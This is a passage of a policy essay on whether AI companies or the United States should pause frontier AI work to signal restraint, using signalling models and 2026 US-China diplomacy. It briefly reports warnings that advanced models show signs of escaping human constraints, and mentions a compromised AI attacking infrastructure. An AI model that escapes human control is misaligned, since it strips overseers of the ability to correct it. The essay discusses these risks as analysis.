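Kydd's model suggests a practical version of this objection. A company that will pause at the last moment races until then, just like a company that will never pause. Rivals can't tell which kind it is, so they have a reason to race harder, which shortens the lead that Plan C needs.

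Alexander replied that he had repeatedly put mutual agreement first. He accepts that the companies might fail to reach one, but doesn't think the better side should then surrender. He compares this to asking Ukraine to stop defending itself, or a country to scrap its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs. Ben Pace (2026), who quotes the reply in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, prefers a different comparison. In his, drug cartels in Mexico are arming to overthrow the government, and a group of citizens arms to overthrow it first, promising to arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. Pace asks whether a government that had defeated the cartels should reward the citizens or arrest them too.

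These comparisons differ because a Ukrainian victory would not threaten the rest of the world, but a victory by the more careful AI company might, if Pace is right about AI. Irving's pause is also closer to a temporary ceasefire than to surrender, because the company keeps its models and can resume training them.

### What a pause would cost

How much a company loses by pausing depends mostly on what it stops. If it stops all work on capabilities, rather than just one training run as Anthropic did, its rivals catch up much faster. It can still sell its existing models, and moving staff to products may even raise its income for a while.

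Suppose A is three months ahead of B, its nearest rival, and six months ahead of the best Chinese developer. A six-month lead over China is plausible for late 2026. A commenter on *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (2026) noted that the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 23 October, scored 162 on an index of AI capabilities. An OpenAI model had first passed that score six months earlier, on 23 April. Abu Baker argued that America could therefore slow down for a month without losing its lead to China.

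Suppose also that A's capabilities stand still during the pause and that A then needs half a month to get its research going again. If the other companies don't reciprocate and continue at their old speed, a one-month pause shortens A's lead by one and a half months, and a two-month pause shortens it by two and a half. A three-month pause would leave A half a month behind B.

If the three-month lead again represents the stakes in the simplified version of Kydd's model, a one-month pause puts half the stakes at risk, which is enough to distinguish a trustworthy side from an untrustworthy one when trust is 0.4. A two-month pause would risk 0.83 of the stakes, more than a trustworthy side would accept even if trust were 0.5.

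To see when a pause is worth this sacrifice, suppose A cares only about how much alignment work it can do before a dangerous AI exists. A month of work with today's models counts as half a month of work with later ones, because Alexander expects later models to be more helpful. If A never pauses, it can use its whole lead at the end and get three months of work. If others respond to A's pause, assume that every rival, including the Chinese developers, stops for a year and restarts when A does.

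| Length of A's pause before an answer | Lead over B if nobody answers | Alignment work if nobody answers | Alignment work if everyone then stops for a year | Chance of an answer at which A breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 1.5 months | 2 months | 8.5 months | 15% |
| Two months | 0.5 months | 1.5 months | 8 months | 23% |

A response counts towards these percentages only if A's pause causes it. No rival had visibly slowed in response to the delays of 2026, so a 15% chance of a worldwide stop looks optimistic.

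But the result depends heavily on how useful alignment work is today. If a month of work with current models is worth as much as a month with later ones, A needs only a 4% chance of reciprocation to justify a one-month pause. If work with current models is worth nothing, the pause loses time even if everyone reciprocates.

China's response matters just as much. If B answers but the Chinese developers keep training, the two American companies can't safely stop for a year. Their best joint pause would last about two and a half months, and A would need a 57% chance of an answer to justify starting. Alexander's objection is strong here, because the companies would do better to save their joint pause for later. A worldwide stop would probably require governments to act. The calculation leaves out any effect A's pause might have on them, although raising awareness is half of the strategy Alexander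 criticizes.

### Waiting for an answer

B could exploit the pause by training as usual until A resumed. It could also delay A's return by opening long talks about the definition, which Irving's company would have invited, or by announcing a pause that stopped only work it had already finished. Meanwhile, it might hire researchers who did not want to move to alignment or products.

A could limit these losses by setting the date it will resume before it pauses. With a three-month lead, it could wait at most about a month or six weeks for a first answer. B might reasonably need longer to end a training run, but it could decide within a month not to start the next one. If B gave no answer by the date A had set, A would resume, and talks alone would not extend the pause.

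Osgood accepted any response meant to reduce tension. A paused company needs more than a friendly statement from its rival, B, because a statement doesn't stop B from catching up. The paused company might extend its pause by two weeks if B let in evaluators who could see what it was training, and for longer if they confirmed that B had stopped. B could define what counts as stopping, provided that the definition covered the work that was closing the gap.

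The company that pauses first would have to accept the same checks. Rob Bensinger's *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"* quotes an earlier debate's argument that a halt by one company or country is "not credible without assurances". Bensinger thought this sounded too strong. Employees might expose a company that only pretended to pause a large training run, but small-scale research is easier to hide, so the company would probably need outside evaluators too.

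#### Does planning to resume weaken the message?

Some people will take A's plan to resume as an admission that the danger is tolerable. They may ask why a rival's refusal to stop would justify resuming if A believes that continuing might kill everyone. Buterin describes a similar reaction to people who have such fears but keep building at full speed. If a company wants to raise the alarm, stopping for good would probably be more effective.

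The planned return does less harm, however, when the aim is to reassure a rival. In Quek's terms, the lost months are a sunk cost, since A can't recover them by resuming. A company that wanted only to win would be reluctant to give up half its lead, even for one month. The planned return also gives B a reason to answer. If A stopped permanently, B could take the lead and keep it, but under Irving's plan A returns to the race if B refuses.

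Kennedy also attached a condition to his halt in 1963, and the Soviet Union still responded. But he could detect a Soviet test almost at once, while A might not learn for months that B had cheated. The condition works best if A states it at the start, because A can then resume without breaking its word. If A announced an open-ended pause and restarted after two months, rivals would have less reason to believe its next announcement.

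Resuming may also be harder than Irving's plan suggests. The blogger wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that AI progress depends on investment momentum that a pause would break, perhaps for many years. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks a stop is unlikely to last extremely long. She compares the worry to refusing to let anyone put out your burning clothes in case you can never get warm again.

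Grace's view is more convincing for a pause of a month or two by one company, because its rivals would still show investors that progress was possible. But investors might move their money to those rivals, and A could then need much more than half a month to recover. If recovery took two months, a one-month pause would use up A's entire lead.

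## Signals of restraint between governments over AI

A worldwide pause would need the Chinese government's agreement, and American AI could threaten China's security as well as its sales. If an American company built AI that outperformed people at almost everything, the United States might gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning lasting power to impose its will on all its rivals. A rival that expected this might attack first. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use such power to threaten their survival.

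Their proposal would let the United States build powerful AI but limit how it uses it. They doubt that a decisive advantage is likely to be possible, but a government could go to war because it mistakenly believes one is. They recommend restraint for the United States' own sake, because a war with a country like China would be extremely harmful to the country even if it had a good chance of winning.

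Foreign governments may not distinguish between the companies that build AI and the state. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind system that surpassed human players at Go, by treating the company's abilities as an extension of American power. Even if China believed that Anthropic's delays were sincere, it would still have to consider what the American government would do with the finished model.

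### Why the usual signals are too weak

Patell and Guest see two main obstacles. The first, which they call the power shift problem, is that the gains from dominance may far exceed anything the United States gives up beforehand.

Suppose the United States would lose 10 points in a preventive war. Dominance would be worth 50 points to an aggressive United States and nothing extra to a restrained one. If only a costly signal can prevent the war, a restrained United States will give up as many as 10 points to send it. An aggressive one will give up as many as 60, because it would both avoid the war and gain dominance. Rivals therefore learn nothing about its intentions from a sunk cost. Installment costs fail for the same reason, since the United States would bear them whether or not it attacked.

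Kydd's model gives more reason for hope because a hostile side loses something by showing restraint early. With AI, nearly all of the gains may come at the end, so an aggressive government would lose little by showing restraint until then.

Tying hands could work in principle. In the example, a penalty of 50 or more for breaking its word would stop even an aggressive United States from attacking. This would be a commitment in Martin's sense, not a signal. But Patell and Guest doubt that anyone could impose so large a penalty. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China, especially if the United States benefited. Other countries usually punish a broken promise by withholding later cooperation, which a dominant United States might no longer need. It would still lose something by ruling as a tyrant instead of prospering peacefully, but probably not enough to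 make the promise believable.

Patell and Guest are somewhat more hopeful about reducible costs. Quek's examples use these costs to make a threat believable, but Patell and Guest use them to make a promise not to attack believable. The United States would hand over something valuable and recover it by not attacking. This arrangement doesn't depend on voters being angry about a broken promise or on other countries keeping their leverage. However, the deposit would have to be worth more to the United States than dominance, and a sum that looks enormous today might look trivial after AI had transformed the economy.

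The second obstacle, the type shift problem, is that a government's aims may change. A new president may want different things, and the same president may become more ambitious as dominance comes within reach. Suppose China would lose 10 points in a preventive war and 100 if the United States later destroyed its independence. Even if China fully trusts today's American leaders, it would prefer war if it saw more than a 10% chance that whoever is in charge later would destroy its independence.

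That threshold assumes China is sure the United States will gain the advantage. If China sees only an even chance that such an advantage is possible, and an even chance that the United States would get it first, the threshold rises to 40%. Patell and Guest think real rivals are uncertain in this way, and that measures too weak to fully reassure a frightened rival might therefore still keep it from going to war. A rival that expects to catch up also needs reassurance only until it does.

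#### An earlier and more hopeful list

Quek's four kinds of cost had already entered the debate about AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a brief by Imbrie, Daniels and Toner for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. They gave examples of each kind:

- public commitments to test AI models, and votes in international bodies, as ways of tying hands
- licensing requirements and large investments in testing facilities as sunk costs
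- continuing verification and accounting for the chips in data centres as installment costs
- investment in models whose workings people can interpret as a reducible cost

A CSET brief applied these ideas to military AI, to governments' promotion of "democratic AI" that respects human rights, and to companies' releases of language models. The brief warned that signals can have unintended costs. For instance, American statements about democratic AI might alienate partners who don't share those values and expose the United States to charges of hypocrisy. The brief also recommended including costly signals in simulated crises and in talks with rivals, so each side could learn how the other interprets them.

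Most of the measures on the 2023 list would be weak signals of restraint today. A government that wanted to dominate others would also want well-tested models that its engineers understood. Accounting for chips is an exception, because it could expose a secret programme.

### What the United States could offer

Patell and Guest accept that no single measure would be enough and suggest combining several. Some need only a political decision, while others depend on technology that nobody has yet built.

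| Measure | How it might reassure a rival | Does it need new technology? |
|---|---|---|
| Regular diplomacy | Officials repeatedly explain American aims | No |
| Respect for sovereignty in model specifications | AI systems refuse to help destroy another state's independence | Not as a statement of intent, but yes as a guarantee |
| Limits built into AI chips | Models lack particular dangerous abilities | Yes, perhaps several years of work |
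| Checks by officials and Congress | A president has more trouble ordering a surprise attack | No |
| Chips or other assets in escrow | The United States forfeits them if it attacks | Not in its simplest form |
| Weapons that can only answer an attack | The United States can't use them to strike first | Yes |
| Automatic loss of key systems after a first strike | An attack damages the attacker's own power | Yes |

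Private diplomatic assurances are cheap talk, but Patell and Guest think repeated contact would help when aims change, because American officials could renew their assurances and learn whether rivals still believed them. The two sides could also use these contacts to negotiate stronger measures.

A model specification is a document that sets out how a developer's AI should behave. The United States has already pledged to respect other countries' sovereignty in the United Nations Charter, and developers could add the same principle to their specifications. This would be a modest signal even if the government could get around it. A guarantee would be much harder to provide, since developers can't yet make a model reliably refuse forbidden requests. A model could also help invent a material or machine for peaceful purposes, and the armed forces could later turn it into a weapon.

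The guarantee would also have to carry over from one model to the next. A model that respected sovereignty might help build a successor that didn't, unless it also refused to do so. But engineers may need to change a model's goals to correct a dangerous fault, and a rule that nobody could remove would prevent some of these corrections. Someone could also use the same method to make a bad principle permanent.

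#### Checks on the president

Institutional checks are easier to introduce. The president could appoint military leaders with a record of caring about sovereignty. The Defense Department could restrict access to AI models that lack the usual safeguards. It could also stop using a procedure that limits what Congress learns about its most secret weapons programmes.

Patell and Guest would also give Congress more say over the use of force, but they point out that the wording would matter. A 2014 bill covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted or were likely to last more than a week. An attack by AI-designed weapons might be over within hours and involve no soldiers. Covert action is another gap, because current law can let a president keep most of Congress uninformed indefinitely.

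These checks address the fear that a later president will be more aggressive, because that president would have to persuade or defy other people. They would be less effective if Congress also wanted dominance. Announcing them could even alarm a rival, which might conclude that the United States expected to have powerful AI weapons soon.

#### Giving up assets or options

In an escrow arrangement, an independent third party would hold American assets and return them only if the United States kept its promise. If the third party returned them on a fixed date, an aggressive government could wait until the next day to attack. Patell and Guest therefore suggest permanently keeping AI chips in a country that the United States has little control over. American companies could use the chips remotely, but the host country could seize or destroy them after an American attack.

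This requires no new technology, but it would require finding a host that China trusted and the United States could not intimidate. The United States might also try to take the chips back by force, but it would then have to strike the host and China at the same time. If it kept enough chips at home, it might not mind losing those abroad.

Patell and Guest use the term "foreclosure guarantees" for measures that remove the option to attack. One version uses weapons that fire only after detecting enemy aggression. A machine must then determine whether an attack has really happened, and either side might try to deceive it. A missile that switches itself off when it enters a particular country's airspace needs a simpler check, because it only has to determine its own location.

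Automatic punishment would have a similar weakness. The United States could, for example, arrange for important military data centres to lose power if it struck first, but a faked American attack could then disable them just when the country needed them. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran is a partial precedent for automatic punishment, because a complaint of serious non-compliance would restore United Nations sanctions unless the Security Council voted to prevent it. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept such constraints today, and they are not sure that it should.

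### Showing that nothing is hidden

A foreclosure guarantee would reassure China only if China could check that the AI systems it knew about were unable to help destroy a rival, or would reliably refuse to, and that there were no powerful systems it didn't know about.

Inspectors could test a known model, but if they found no dangerous ability, that would not prove the model lacked one. The United States would also want to hide how the model worked, so that the inspectors did not learn how to build a better one. Even a convincing test could soon be out of date, because anyone with access to a model's weights can cheaply undo much of the training that makes it refuse requests. Patell and Guest therefore note that the United States might have to prove that nobody had altered the model after the test.

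Inspectors may struggle to find AI systems they don't already know about, because governments can hide a great deal, as the Soviet biological weapons programme showed. Large AI models should leave more signs than germ laboratories did, since training them takes many specialised chips and a lot of electricity. Patell and Guest think inspectors might have to track large amounts of computing power throughout the country to rule out secret data centres.

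Such tracking would be intrusive, and it would become less reliable if developers learned to train dangerous models with fewer chips. It could still be useful, because a government planning to cheat would need to hide purchases, power supplies and staff for months, which is riskier than publishing a false promise.

Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that a workable safety pact would set shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, so that each side could restrain itself, confident that the other was constrained too. The 1963 test ban worked in much this way, but a training run is far harder to detect from abroad than an atmospheric explosion, so it would be harder for an AI pact to avoid relying on trust.

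### What governments did in 2026

In May 2026 President Donald Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, met in Beijing and agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)). The previous official talks had taken place two years earlier, according to Xiao's *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026). Xiao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, wanted practical cooperation to continue alongside competition.

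In September, during Xi's visit to Washington, the two governments formally established the dialogue and agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces their announcements, which are almost identical except that the American one uses the term "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. ABC News reported that the two sides also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

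An incident channel can prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, written before the agreement, gives the example of a compromised AI system attacking vital infrastructure in several countries. Each government would need to reach experts on the other side before it mistook the attack for a deliberate one. A government that hoped to dominate the other would also want to avoid an accidental war, so agreeing to the channel was weak evidence of restraint.

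Using the alert channel could be more informative, because a government that promptly reported its own failure would reveal something embarrassing and perhaps useful to its rival. But two days before the leaders met again in November, the public still didn't know who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)).

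On 10 November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected America and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he wanted the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". In September, however, Trump had said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to keep America's lead.

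Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). But Trump opposed global rules that might constrain the technology, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The agreement will not bind either country until they agree on what "minimum guardrails" means.

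#### Promises to companies and the wider world

The United States took a more practical step at home on 29 September, when Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed in December to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Amodei said the accord advocated steps similar to Anthropic's own use of embedded evaluators.

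Audits might eventually help the United States prove that its companies had slowed down. But China has no particular reason to trust auditors whom American companies choose and pay, and the American government gives up little by asking for audits.

On 30 November, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain plans to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). But Burnham indicated that these international principles should come before a British AI law, so the proposal did not yet bind anyone in Britain.

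Chinese official language also became more serious. An essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned in November that advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. This may mean the Chinese leadership has its own reasons to slow down, but a government that wanted its rival to slow down first could easily publish the same essay.

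#### The chip controls

American limits on chip exports cost more than any of these statements. BigGo Finance reported that the United States tightened its restrictions on advanced AI chips just before the Shenzhen summit. According to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), analysts thought the new limits would test the fragile improvement in relations. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) listed AI chips among the main disputes the leaders left unresolved.

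| Step in 2026 | What it costs the government | Why a government seeking dominance might do the same |
|---|---|---|
| American-Chinese dialogue and incident channel | Very little | It would also want to avoid an accidental war |
| White House accord | Very little, since the companies pay | It would want safer and more reliable models |
| Britain's proposed compact | Very little so far | It could support principles and delay binding rules |
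| Chinese warnings about loss of control | Very little | It would want its rival to slow down |
| American chip controls | Lost exports and worse relations with China | It would want to preserve its lead |

American export controls gave China evidence that the United States meant to win, because the United States was losing money to keep its rival behind. The controls don't prove aggressive aims, since a country that only feared Chinese dominance might impose them too. But China has more reason to judge American intentions by this costly policy than by an agreement to talk.

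### A pause to show China that America is serious

The AI Futures Project wants the United States to send a much stronger signal. Lifland proposes that the country pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and "signal seriousness to China", and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing and look for ways to slow China.

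In July, the group had already argued for an agreement between the major powers. Its plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*, calls for the United States and China to pause frontier research temporarily while developers put safeguards in place (Semafor). Companies in several countries would then make their models more capable slowly, under checks, perhaps over a decade instead of a single year (Axios, *First look*, 2026).

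Lifland wants to involve China mainly because making the risk very small would take many years. The American lead is much shorter than that, so the United States can't gain enough time by using it up. Amodei disagrees, at least in emphasis. In Lifland's reading, Amodei seems to think that a slowdown within the United States could make the risk very small.

#### What a pause would reveal

A pause avoids part of the power shift problem because it reduces a government's chance to dominate, which an aggressive government values much more than a restrained one does. In the earlier example, the United States would lose 10 points in a preventive war, and dominance would be worth 50 points to an aggressive government. Suppose also that China has a 20% chance of starting a war unless something reassures it, and that the United States has a 50% chance of gaining dominance if there is no war. If the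 United States pauses, either type of government loses 1 point from delayed benefits, and its chance of dominance falls to 20%.

| What the United States does | Average payoff if restrained | Average payoff if aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Sends no signal | −2 | 18 |
| Spends 1 point on a gesture that China believes | −1 | 24 |
| Makes a pause that China believes | −1 | 9 |

Both a restrained and an unrestrained United States would be willing to burn money to signal restraint, but only a restrained one would pause, because pausing means giving up part of its lead.

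The signal would fail if war were certain without it. An aggressive United States would then get −10 by refusing to pause and 9 by pausing, so it would pause too and hope to dominate later. This is a reason to act early, and it is consistent with Patell and Guest's conclusion that restraint is easiest to demonstrate when rivals are worried but not yet convinced of the worst.

#### The American objection

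The calculation is based on a restrained United States losing only 1 point from a pause. Amodei argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that a moratorium would make America lose its competitive edge over China. If a pause raised China's chance of dominance by five percentage points, and the United States would lose 50 points under Chinese dominance, the pause would add 2.5 points to the expected US loss, more than the 2 points it saved by preventing war.

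Lifland could reply that the figures leave out the danger from AI itself. If racing is likely to end in disaster for both countries, the benefit of a pause that leads to an agreement goes far beyond preventing a war. The disagreement depends partly on how dangerous the technology is and on whether China would respond. A two-month pause would use up about a third of a six-month lead, which seems survivable if the United States sets a date for resuming. An open-ended pause would be much harder to justify if China did not respond.

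#### How China might interpret it

Chinese commentators have already interpreted American talk of slowing down AI as an attempt to contain China. Qi (2026) quotes several of them in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, an article in the state-run Global Times. One, Ma Jihua, said that American companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running". Germany's naval attaché had expressed similar suspicions about Churchill's proposed naval holiday.

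Some evidence supported these experts' view. In his first essay on pacing, Amodei also asked the United States to strengthen its controls on chip exports, and in his second he repeated that it should hold "the line on export controls" while seeking China's cooperation. A joint slowdown on those terms would leave China behind and limit its means of catching up.

A pause by the United States alone would be harder to dismiss in this way, because it would help China catch up. But China would have to believe the pause was real. The evaluators inside Anthropic work for an American nonprofit, and China could not see whether a military laboratory had continued in secret. Lifland's plan to slow China down if talks failed might also make the pause look like an ultimatum.

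Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, thinks some pressure is necessary. He agrees that China won't accept an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place, but wants the United States to use the threat of throttling to encourage a mutual agreement. Osgood would have objected that threats and conciliation destroy each other's credibility. The two could be compatible if the United States said exactly which restrictions it would lift and what China had to do in return. But that would be a negotiation, and China would not learn much about American aims from a willingness to make such a trade.

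Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends a slower approach, in which the two sides would begin with narrow technical risks, deal with export controls separately, and discuss firm limits only after gradual steps had built a minimum of trust. This is close to Osgood's plan, and like his early steps it would be easy to begin but would reveal little. It also takes time that people who expect dangerous AI soon don't think they have. Before the September meeting, the Center for American Progress argued that important groups might not discuss pacing until one of the two governments treated it as a real possibility. The agreed dialogue covers the risks and benefits of AI, which leaves room for pacing without committing either side to discuss it.

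### Three signals compared

An American pause, chips in escrow and looser chip controls would each give China a different kind of evidence. In the table, the United States acts first and China has promised nothing.

| Signal | Cost to the United States | What China could see | How easily the United States could reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-month pause in AI research | About a third of a six-month lead | Very little without inspectors | It could resume at once but could not recover the lost time |
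| A large share of its AI chips in escrow abroad | Some inconvenience, and the chips themselves if it attacks | The chips abroad, but not every chip at home | It would need the host's consent or force |
| Looser controls on chip exports | Part of its lead, offset by income from sales | The chips it receives | It could stop new sales but not recall chips already delivered |

The pause would be the best evidence of what today's leaders want, if China could verify it, because a government racing for dominance would be reluctant to lose two months. But it would be weak evidence about the next president, who could start a new race with the same companies and data centres.

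Escrow, by contrast, would reveal little about a government's present aims, because sending chips abroad is easy if the government can still use them. But it could restrain later leaders, because the host would still have the chips after an election and could punish a president who attacked. This would deter an attack only if the United States depended on those chips and China knew that it did.

Looser export controls are the easiest of the three to see. China could confirm for itself that the chips had arrived, and no later president could take them back. But American chipmakers would profit from the sales, so China could attribute them to commercial motives, as with Kennedy's sale of wheat in 1963. The chips would also speed up Chinese AI development. If reassurance is meant to let both countries slow down, the United States would be working against that aim by supplying more of the chips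 it wants China to use carefully.

A short pause would avoid that problem. The United States could announce its length in advance and invite Chinese technical experts to check that the largest declared training runs had stopped. The experts could not rule out a secret programme, but they would learn more than they could from a speech. The United States could ask China for the same access before extending the pause.
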